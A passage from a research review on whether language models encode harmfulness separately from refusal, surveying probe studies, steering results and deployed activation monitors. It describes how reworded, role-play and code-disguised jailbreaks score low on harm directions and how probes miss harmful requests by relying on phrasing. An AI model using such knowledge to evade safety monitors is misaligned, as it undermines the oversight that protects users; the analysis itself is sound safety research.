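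Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that in 71 of 75 separately pretrained models, the identity of the instruction's last token explained 97–99% of the variance in scores on the harmfulness direction. The standard deviation left after accounting for the last token is therefore 10–17% of the original (the square roots of 0.01 and 0.03).

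This could explain part of the clustering result. Suppose the harmful requests come from a dataset whose items usually end in a word, and the harmless ones from a dataset whose items usually end in a full stop. Requests of the same kind would then resemble each other at the last token, whether or not the model refuses them. The harmful requests it accepts and the harmless ones it refuses would land where Zhao and colleagues found them, even if the model had no representation of harm at that position.

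It doesn't explain the steering results so easily. A direction that recorded only punctuation should not make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. The likelier possibility is that the direction is a mixture,

v = a·t + b·g

where t marks how the instruction ends and g marks something related to harm. If instructions vary much more in t than in g, the last token will account for nearly all the variation in scores. Steering adds both parts, though, and the model may respond mainly to g. A direction can therefore change judgements of harm when researchers add it to activations and still be a poor measure of harm when they project activations onto it.

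The scores seem to reflect something about the requests beyond the effect of the last token. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average score for each last token and compared models trained on the same data in separate runs. The remaining scores still correlated at 0.74 between models, which is too high for random variation. They could reflect harmfulness, but they could also reflect the requests' topic or length. Testing the direction against word-only baselines would help to tell these apart.

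The 75 models have a billion parameters each, while the smallest version of Llama 2 has seven billion. A larger model may add more information about the whole request to the last token's activation, which would reduce the share of the variance that the token explains. Until someone repeats the control on larger models, the clustering result is weaker evidence for a harm signal than the inversion test.

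### The two directions in newer models

*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) computes both directions in five families of chat model, as part of a method for training models to refuse whenever they detect harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. A researcher who looked at only one layer might therefore conclude that harmfulness and refusal are the same thing, or that they are unrelated, depending on the layer.

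Chua and colleagues report that, when the model has just read the prompt, the two directions are most cleanly separated in Llama and Gemma and least in Mistral and Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with the cosines they report for Qwen 2.5 7B, which are between 0.05 and 0.17 across most layers, about as low as in Llama 2. At the least, a figure for one model and layer doesn't carry over to another.

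Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness directions from the model's replies, by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless responses. A direction computed this way can't depend on how the instruction ended. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it remains aligned with the direction from prompts, so the prompt direction is probably not just a record of final tokens. The two are less aligned in Qwen 2.5 7B, where their cosine at layer 27 is 0.31. Alignment also doesn't show that what the directions share is harmfulness. Harmful prompts and replies are both about poisons, weapons and break-ins more often than harmless ones are, so a direction for dangerous topics would appear in both.

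Their results for three jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B show how far the scores can depart from their names:

- **Role-play.** Prompts that give the model an unrestricted persona scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, as Zhao and colleagues' account predicts.
- **Rewording.** Prompts that another model had rewritten scored *below* ordinary harmless prompts on harmfulness, at nearly every layer, but high on refusal.
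- **Code.** Requests disguised as programming tasks scored much like harmless prompts on both.

The reworded prompts are the most awkward case. These jailbreaks succeeded despite high refusal scores, and they asked for harmful things despite low harmfulness scores. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewording makes the requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. If so, the harmfulness direction responds at least partly to how a request is framed. Such framing could also fool a human reader, so the low scores don't prove that the direction ignores harm, but they do show that a harmful request can score low on it.

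The signal also appears at different times. When the model began to answer the reworded prompts, its activations scored about as high on the reply-based harmfulness direction as they did for openly harmful requests, while the disguised programming tasks scored only moderately. A low score at the end of the instruction therefore doesn't rule out a high one later.

### Harmful, or to be refused?

The experiments support the existence of a harm-related signal that is distinct from the decision to refuse. This separates a judgement from an action, whereas Hare's division was between a neutral description and an attitude. Refusing is an action because a person can disapprove of a request and still carry it out. The experiments do not show whether the judgement of harm has separate descriptive and evaluative parts.

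They also leave open what the judgement is about. Steering towards "harmful" might work because it makes the model treat a cake recipe as dangerous, illegal or something its developers wanted it to refuse. Any of these could lead the model to refuse the recipe and to answer "Certainly" when asked whether the recipe could cause harm. The signal may also vary between kinds of harm, as Zhao and colleagues found.

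The four groups of requests can't distinguish harmfulness from the closely related concept of whether a request *ought* to be refused. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from actual refusal, but the models should have refused the harmful requests they answered and answered the harmless ones they refused. A direction for "ought to be refused" would therefore sort the four groups the same way as a direction for harmfulness.

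A better test would use requests whose harm to people doesn't match whether the model ought to refuse them, such as the unfavourable job reference and the copyrighted song lyrics discussed earlier. The reference should score higher than the lyrics if the direction tracks harm to people, and lower if it tracks what the model ought to refuse.

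## Whether probes read harm or surface cues

The harmful and harmless requests in a probe's training datasets usually come from different sources, so the probe can do well on unseen requests from those datasets by relying on surface cues. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for harmful requests mainly rely on such cues.

### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

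Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one dataset of harmful requests with one of harmless requests. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on test requests from the same two datasets.

Accuracy fell sharply on datasets the probes weren't trained on. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. It correctly classified 99.5% of unseen requests from those two datasets and 86.0% of requests from Dolly, which also contains ordinary instructions. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful requests, it caught just 41.7% and 29.0%. Probes for larger models did no better. One trained on the same data for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 13.0% of HarmBench.

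Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often each word or short phrase occurs in each class, to find out how much of the original success required a language model. In tests on the training datasets, these classifiers were right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. If counting words is enough to separate two datasets, a probe's success in separating them is no evidence that it detects anything more. However, these results don't prove that the probes used the same words as the classifiers.

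Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the cleaned requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned requests, the false alarms mostly disappeared.

| Model | Cleaned AdvBench flagged | After rephrasing | Cleaned HarmBench flagged | After rephrasing |
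|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

These probes clearly depended on phrasing, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned requests were odd English, unlike anything in the harmless training data. Rephrasing may have helped partly by turning them back into normal sentences.

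Individual words also affected the probes' results. On XSTest's safe prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process, the probes had false positive rates of 40% to 80%.

Changing the type of probe didn't help much. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also correctly classified only 23% to 30% of cleaned requests. Probes on activations from the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate on the training datasets but failed on AdvBench much as the later-layer probes did.

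When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models were right about at least 96.5% of the harmful ones and 99.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. This is plausible, but the test used the original requests, which a classifier could mostly sort by their words. Asking about the cleaned requests would have been more informative.

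They also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation and found the cleaned requests close to the harmful originals. But if phrasing varies much more than harm does, such a plot will mostly show phrasing and can miss a direction for harm.

### Training on alarming words in both classes

In Wang and colleagues' training data, a word like "bomb" would appear almost only in harmful requests. Tsatsos instead trained probes on XSTest, where the safe and unsafe prompts share their alarming words. The activations came from four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt left out of training, together with its unsafe counterpart. For example, a probe tested on homonyms such as "kill" had been trained on the other types.

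The probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best of several text-only classifiers used sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.728. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on average, and they were ahead on every group of prompts in every model. The models' activations therefore contain information that separates these prompts and that simple word statistics don't capture.

The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, which other people wrote by a different method. The probes' AUCs for ranking toxic prompts above harmless ones that sound harmful were 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. The lead ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.20 for the largest model. At their default threshold, an estimated harm probability of one half, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sound harmful.

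The same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and their AUC for toxic prompts against Alpaca was 0.944 to 0.998. A high AUC may mean only that the harmless examples were easy to tell from the toxic ones. These probes would raise few false alarms for a developer whose users mostly ask for recipes and spreadsheets, but might raise many if the users are nurses or security researchers.

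Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after a developer trains the model further. In each model family, Tsatsos applied the base model's probe unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model built from the same base. The difference-of-means direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. This result is useful for developers who want to reuse a probe, but it gives little evidence about what the probe detects, since a probe that tracked particular words could work just as well after further training.

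### When the threshold fails and when the ranking fails

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold and Tsatsos mainly reports AUC, so some of their disagreement could come from the choice of measure. Suppose a probe's scores on its training datasets form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 1.5 for harmful requests and −1.5 for harmless ones. With a threshold of 0, the probe catches 93% of harmful requests. Its AUC is 0.98.

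Now suppose that different phrasing in a new dataset lowers every score by 2. The harmful requests then average −0.5, so the probe catches only 31% of them. The AUC is still 0.98, because the order of the requests hasn't changed, and moving the threshold to −2 would restore the original performance.

Tsatsos found one such failure, in which a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Overfitting may explain part of this drop. The probes were trained on all of XSTest, and a linear rule can fit 450 prompts in thousands of dimensions almost perfectly, so their scores on those prompts were probably more extreme than they would be on new ones.

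A shifted threshold can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' results. In the example, the shift that reduces the catch rate to 31% also reduces false alarms to almost zero. The real probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 29% of HarmBench but still flagged 14% of Dolly's harmless instructions. If both sets of scores form bell curves with the same spread, these two rates are enough to estimate the AUC:

AUC = Φ((z(0.29) − z(0.14)) / √2) ≈ 0.65

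Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and z is the inverse of Φ. As a check, we can apply the formula to the shares of OR-Bench prompts that Tsatsos's probes flagged. It gives AUCs within about 0.01 of the measured ones for all four models. An AUC near 0.65 would put Wang and colleagues' probe close to the weakest of Tsatsos's.

Other probes in the study did worse. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. One probe trained on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. Moving the threshold is unlikely to fix these probes, because they seem to score Dolly's requests higher than HarmBench's. They may have learned something like the difference between a question and a command, which would depend on how each dataset's prompts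 are worded.

But a probe that ranks two datasets in the wrong order may still rank requests correctly within each one. Each dataset's style may add its own amount to every score, as a topic does in the additive model described earlier, so a harmful request written in Dolly's style might still outscore Dolly's harmless instructions. Comparing HarmBench with Dolly cannot separate the effect of harm from the effect of style, because HarmBench has no harmless requests and Dolly has no harmful ones. If style raises every score, a probe that flags 79% of cleaned requests might still score "bomb" above "bread" every time.

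The two papers' results are therefore closer than their headline figures suggest. In both, thresholds don't transfer to new datasets, and ranking also gets worse. Tsatsos's better results on XSTest probably come more from training on data with alarming words in both classes than from using AUC.

### High scores from an untrained model

Maruyama and Pace tested how much of a high AUC can come from the datasets alone. They computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, using saved copies of the model that its developers released. They took the harmful requests from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The study is exploratory and covers only one model, and LessWrong's automated screening rejected the report, so it deserves little weight by itself.

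The AUC was already about 0.9 or higher at the start of training, when the model's weights are close to random and it can't have learned what harm is. Even an untrained model gives each token its own vector, so requests with different words have different average activations, and a direction can separate them.

When a language model rewrote the test requests in different vocabulary, the AUC at the start of training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then rose unevenly and was high in the final chat model. This suggests that training makes the direction capture more than the words themselves.

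Maruyama and Pace also used Wang and colleagues' cleaned requests, this time measuring whether the harmful originals scored higher than the cleaned versions. The AUC was roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in the untrained model and rose fairly steadily during training. If this holds for other models, the probes in *False Sense of Security* may have partly ranked "bomb" above "bread" even though both scored above the threshold for harmful. When the harmless requests were the rephrased versions, the AUC was again high from early in training, presumably because the two classes once more differed in style.

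### Probes with narrower targets

Developers who build probes for deployed models have mostly chosen narrower targets than harm in general. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using labels from security experts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a probe for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) describes a probe trained on more than a million passages from conversations. A language model labelled the passages by answering fixed questions about the company's policy.

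McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probed for high-stakes conversations, a broader target than harmfulness. A conversation is high-stakes if what the model says or does could have serious consequences. A patient's question about a drug dose can be high-stakes without being a harmful request.

| Probe | Linear? | Errors on harmful or high-stakes cases | Errors on other cases |
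|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, simplest probe | Yes | Missed 13.7% of short attack requests | Flagged 11.4% of harmless security requests that resemble attacks |
| Kramár and colleagues, preferred probe | No | Missed 8.6% of the same attack requests | Flagged 6.7% of the same harmless requests |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes, over all layers together | About 1.4% of recorded jailbreak attempts succeeded | Flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, by choice of threshold |
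| McKenzie and colleagues | No | Missed 57% of high-stakes cases | Flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, by choice of threshold |
| Alfano and colleagues | No | Missed 6.9% of harmful passages | Flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each group used different test data and some counted whole conversations while others counted passages or single requests. Still, the results show that probes can be useful on tasks where looking for particular words would work badly. For example, Kramár and colleagues' harmless security requests include questions about how attackers carried out the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, and these questions share much vocabulary with requests for help with an attack.

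Linear directions account for only some of this success. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is linear, but it joins the activations from every layer into one vector and got worse when they used fewer layers, so it doesn't show that harmfulness has a good direction in any one layer. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe learns how much to weight each token, though averaging linear scores over the tokens did almost as well.

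A linear probe can also fail because of how it combines token scores, rather than because of its direction. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 99.1% of attack requests hidden in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over several hundred thousand. Another version also learned a linear direction by averaging, but then scored each prompt by the highest value of a running average. It missed only 1.7% of these attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, because a long prompt has many places where a high score can occur. It also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

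### Error rates in use

The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to the conversations a probe flags. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues used the probe to send suspicious conversations to a second classifier that needed more compute. The probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's flags led to a refusal. Using the probe as a filter greatly reduced the compute the system needed, but refusing every request it flagged would turn away many harmless users. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

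McKenzie and colleagues similarly conclude that neither their probe nor the best language model they tested is good enough to act alone if false alarms directly affect users. The probe had a mean AUC above 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases when they allowed false alarms on 1% of the others. The language model caught 55%.

McKenzie and colleagues also had difficulty removing surface cues from their data. The first training examples GPT-4o wrote relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages to fit them. They also filtered out examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily, such as those containing "minor" or "trivial". The finished probe still misclassified a message from someone who had used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. Removing the word "emergency" corrected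 the error. The probe could also make the opposite error on prompts that promoted "responsible money laundering".

Alfano and colleagues provide a recent example of a threshold that doesn't carry over to new data. They set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The same threshold flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless requests in CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests from Meta. On CyberSecEval, the probe's ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones held up much better than its catch rate. Its AUC was 0.962, but it caught only 78.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 93.1% of the harmful passages in the main test. A stricter threshold caught 67.6% of the harmful requests.

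Anthropic's interpretability team now gives monitoring a high priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so inspecting their text may reveal less. The team's monitors rely largely on tools that translate activations into text, rather than on linear probes for harm, and the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

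### An inseparable concept or poor training data?

The failures may seem to support the view that evaluation can't be separated from description. A probe learns some neutral feature of harmful requests, such as their phrasing, and then misclassifies new cases, much as McDowell's outsider misapplies "chaste".

But most of the cases the probes got wrong can be judged without understanding the purpose of the concept. Nobody needs to understand a community's values to see that a request about baking bread is harmless, though judging who counts as chaste may require knowing why a community admires restraint. A probe for a purely descriptive concept could make the same mistake. If every training request about horses were a question and every other request were a command, a probe for horses would probably flag questions about cows.

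Better data also reduces the failures, as we would expect if data were the problem. Tsatsos trained probes on data with alarming words in both classes, and they clearly beat the text classifiers on unseen types of XSTest prompt. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe significantly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they wanted to use it. Alfano and colleagues found that performance kept improving up to about a million labelled passages, with no clear sign of levelling off.

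The weak results on OR-Bench are the best candidate for evidence of a deeper problem, because they remained after Tsatsos had controlled for alarming words in training. We would expect them if the outsider claim is true and a probe counts as an outsider. We would also expect them from a probe trained on only 450 prompts and tested on labels that language models had assigned. We can't predict these scores from inseparability alone.

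The successes don't count strongly against the philosophers either. A written policy on cyberattacks settles many evaluative questions before training begins, such as when testing a system's defences becomes an attack on it. The datasets also leave out many of the borderline cases where people would disagree, and a grasp of the concept's point should matter most in those cases. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or rated with low confidence. Alfano and colleagues left a passage unlabelled if their policy questions could lead to different verdicts, and they excluded those passages from both training and testing.

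A fairer test would compare probes for harmfulness with probes for a descriptive concept, using equally good training data and equally misleading surface cues for both. If the harmfulness probes still generalised worse to new cases on which informed people agree, poor data alone would not explain the difference.

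## One direction for harm or several

Fraud, hate speech, weapons and privacy violations differ so much that a model could represent each with its own direction. In that case, a probe trained on all of them could still fail on a new kind of harm. Researchers have tested for a common direction by training a separate probe for each kind of harm and comparing the results.

### Fifty-five probes

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm in the CategoricalHarmfulQA dataset, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe to distinguish ten prompts of its kind from ten ordinary Alpaca instructions. They used the output of the model's attention components, which move information between tokens, because it worked slightly better than the residual stream. Mean test accuracy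 was 0.90 and varied little between kinds of harm.

Shah and colleagues then asked how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors occupy. They stacked the vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Each squared singular value is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is the smallest K for which

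(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) ≥ τ

where n is the number of singular values and τ is a threshold such as 0.95.

Suppose the probes for fraud, weapons and hate speech have weights (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0). The squared weights sum to 75 on the first axis and 2 on the second. The first axis therefore accounts for 75/77 of the total, or 97%, which is above the threshold τ = 0.95, so the effective rank is 1. If the fraud and weapons probes were (5, 2) and (5, −2) instead, the first axis would account for only 90% and the effective rank would be 2.

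At a threshold of τ = 0.95, the 55 real vectors had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors were equally long and equally far apart, a rank of 1 would require a cosine of about 0.95 between any two of them, or an angle of roughly 18°. In Qwen2 7B, the effective rank fell to 1 only at lower thresholds.

### The shared comparison group

All 55 probes used Alpaca prompts as the harmless class, and this alone could make their directions similar. Treat each probe as roughly a difference of means. Let m stand for whatever the harmful prompts have in common, c_k for what is specific to kind k, and a for the mean of the Alpaca prompts. Then

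w_k ≈ (m + c_k) − a = (m − a) + c_k

The term m − a appears in every probe. It includes any shared representation of harmfulness, but also any difference in length or style between the two datasets and any peculiarity of the few Alpaca prompts. If the specific parts are perpendicular to one another and to m − a, the effective rank is 1 whenever m − a is at least 4.3 times as long as each of them. A large enough difference in style would therefore produce an effective rank of 1, even if the 55 kinds of harm shared nothing else.

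Maruyama and Pace found with Olmo 3 that such differences can be large enough for even an untrained model to separate BeaverTails from Alpaca. The choice of harmless examples can also hide other weaknesses. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that harm representations get worse in languages with fewer resources, but that this shows up only when the harmless prompts are hard to distinguish from the harmful ones.

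A simple control would be to train probes for harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, against the same Alpaca prompts. If these probes also had an effective rank of 1 when their prompts came from a single source, the original result would be little evidence about harm. A better design would pair each kind of harm with its own harmless counterparts, so that the fraud probe had to distinguish committing fraud from preventing it.

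Other results from Shah and colleagues suggest that the common direction is at least partly an artefact. They combined the probes into one detector, which flagged a prompt if any of the 55 probes did, and tested it on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy was only 0.65, although the two kinds of prompt should be easy to tell apart. The detector was more accurate in the middle layers, and in the earliest and latest layers it tended to classify harmful requests as safe.

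The individual probes were also less related to their topics than their names suggest. Shah and colleagues listed the ten words that scored highest on some of the probes. The lists for weapons and data theft, which came from different layers, had nine words in common, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". A probe scored the word "weapons" at 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening "kitchen knives and other cooking weapons".

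When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups didn't match the dataset's broader categories of harm. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. The model could still represent what is specific to each kind of harm, since ten prompts may be too few to measure it.

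### Removing the first direction

Shah and colleagues next removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The new directions were also similar to one another, though less so than the original ones. Their effective rank was 1 in every layer once τ was lowered to 0.84.

If a new probe can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after the first probe's direction is removed, that direction doesn't hold all the information that separates the two classes, though it may still be enough for a detector. Suppose the harmful prompts average (3, 4), the harmless ones average (0, 0), and the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves a difference of 4 in the second, which a new probe can use. The two coordinates might represent different aspects of harm, the same aspect twice,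 or harm and writing style.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a single kind of harm. In a Gemma model, a linear probe separated self-harm posts from other posts well, but the two classes were not far apart relative to their spread along the difference-of-means direction. The paper infers that the signal is spread across many dimensions. However, a linear probe also uses only one direction, which may give weight to thousands of dimensions. The result therefore shows that the difference of means was a poor choice of direction, but it doesn't rule out that another single direction would work.

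Interventions suggest that the shared direction in Llama is not the model's own measure of harm. Removing it changed the share of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 91%. If the model needed this direction to recognise harmful requests, we would expect replies to become less safe. Steering away from the direction made nearly all replies safe, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that steering away from their harmfulness direction made a model treat a bomb as harmless. The two directions probably represent different things, despite their similar names.

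### The geometry of refusal

Work on refusal gives more reason not to count concepts by counting directions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for regions of activation space in which every direction affects refusal. The regions they found are cones, which consist of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the effect became less reliable as dimensions were added. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension, perhaps because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest).

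Two edges of such a cone are perpendicular but still affect the same behaviour. Because perpendicular directions can also interact in later layers, Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter kind of independence, in which intervening on one direction doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer. They found several refusal directions that nearly meet this standard, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than perpendicularity.

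In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found directions for 11 kinds of refusal, grouped by the reason for refusing. In Gemma 2 9B, these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the effective rank at τ = 0.95 would be 10 out of a possible 11. Most of the directions were computed against the same set of harmless prompts, so a shared comparison group doesn't always produce an effective rank of 1, though it may account for some of the similarity between the directions.

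Steering with any of these directions had much the same effect. But the main comparison used such high steering strengths that Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts with every direction, which left little room for differences to appear. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left the refusal rate on the test set at about 50%, as it was without steering.

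The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. One made it stress that it isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions led it to mention harm or illegality. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small core of features shared across the kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few kinds.

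### Common and specific parts of harm

Harm may have a similar structure. Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of harm also suggests this. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) tests it more directly than the 55 probes do. It takes a direction for each of 11 kinds of harm, subtracts the part that lies along a general harm direction, and steers harmless instructions with the remainder. For some kinds, the remainder still made a harmless instruction appear harmful to the model, while for others it mainly represented the topic.

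The 11 kinds of harm, ranked by strength of effect, came in much the same order in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Random noise would not produce such agreement, although using the same prompts for all three models could contribute to it. The remainders may also work by raising the general harm signal in later layers, even though they are perpendicular to it in one layer. In that case, they would all contribute to a single judgement of harm instead of representing separate ones.

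There is also evidence that models use a common mechanism to write harmful replies, a different task from recognising harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) finds that different kinds of harmful output depend on overlapping sets of weights, and that these sets barely overlap with the weights used to answer trivia questions.

### How the score develops across layers

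A direction from one layer may miss harms that the model recognises in earlier or later layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, computed a separate harm direction for each layer and used it to score the last token by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts scored near zero for about the first eight layers, then their scores rose steadily to 0.4 or more. Harmless prompts stayed near zero on average.

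The pattern varied with the kind of harm. In the table, the onset is the first layer where the score passes a fixed threshold, and the last column gives the share of layer-to-layer steps in which the score rose.

| Kind of prompt | Mean onset (of 32 layers) | Steps at which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 7.4 | 83% |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 81% |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 75% |
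| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 77% |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 72% |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 79% |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 58% |
| Harmless | – | 49% |

Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that one direction per layer isn't enough for diffuse harms such as stereotypes, and suggest using several. Stereotypes were also the clear outlier in OLMo 2 7B. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain the rising scores of jailbreaks by saying that these prompts hide their purpose and reveal it gradually. But jailbreaks pass the threshold about seven layers earlier than direct requests, and they should pass it later if hidden intent took more layers to work out. The early layers may just be responding to the unusual style of jailbreak prompts.

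Each layer has its own direction, so a curve that rises across layers may reflect different representations of harm at different depths rather than one signal growing stronger. In the study of self-harm, directions from the first and last thirds of one Gemma model had an average cosine similarity of only 0.135 on one dataset.

Using every layer detected harmful prompts only slightly better than using the best single layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. In Llama, F1 rose from 85.5 with the best single layer to 86.3 with all the layers. The gain was 1.3 points in Mistral and 0.8 in OLMo 2, though another table in the paper implies 1.8 for OLMo 2. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the harm directions in Llama with random ones, the detector still scored 77.2.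 Much of its success therefore didn't depend on finding a direction for harm.

### Do curved boundaries help?

A linear probe may also fall short because harm depends on combinations of features that the model hasn't yet combined. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested probes that add products of coordinates to the usual weighted sum:

s(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

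In the earlier example of the doctor and the drug, no linear rule on x₁ and x₂ could identify harm, but the product x₁x₂ does so immediately. It is 1 in both harmful cases and −1 in both harmless ones. Oldfield and colleagues included products of up to five coordinates and trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training examples, many of them written to get past safeguards. They report these F1 scores on its test set:

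| Model | Linear probe | Fifth-order probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

These gains are small given that the probe has about 1.4 million parameters in Gemma, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. In Qwen, the extra terms added 1.85 points on held-out training data but almost nothing on the test set, so they may have fit peculiarities of the training data. The results suggest that, by the middle layers, the models have done most of the combining this dataset requires.

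The gap between probes was larger than average for some kinds of harm. In Gemma, the fifth-order probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on requests about social stereotypes and individuals' private information. The stereotype result agrees with Mohammad and Bayazıt's. Whether a request for someone's address is harmful depends on who wants it and why, so combinations plausibly matter more for privacy than for requests to build a bomb.

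Oldfield and colleagues also tested their Gemma probes on other datasets. The linear probe caught 99% of 200 HarmBench requests, whereas one of Wang and colleagues' probes for a Gemma model of the same size had caught none. Larger and more varied training data seems to matter far more than the shape of the boundary. However, this test included only harmful requests, so it couldn't measure false alarms. On ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, the fifth-order probe raised F1 from 46.3 to 57.7 and reduced false alarms from 12.5% to 8.0%.

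Some of the remaining false alarms are disagreements about labels, which adding more directions would not correct. ToxicChat labels a request for a love story "where the girl dies" as harmless, but the non-linear probes flagged it. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that probes learn their training dataset's standard for what to allow.

### A common direction without a common description

The evidence fits a mixed structure better than either extreme. Suppose that the vector marking harm of kind k is

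v_k = g + r_k

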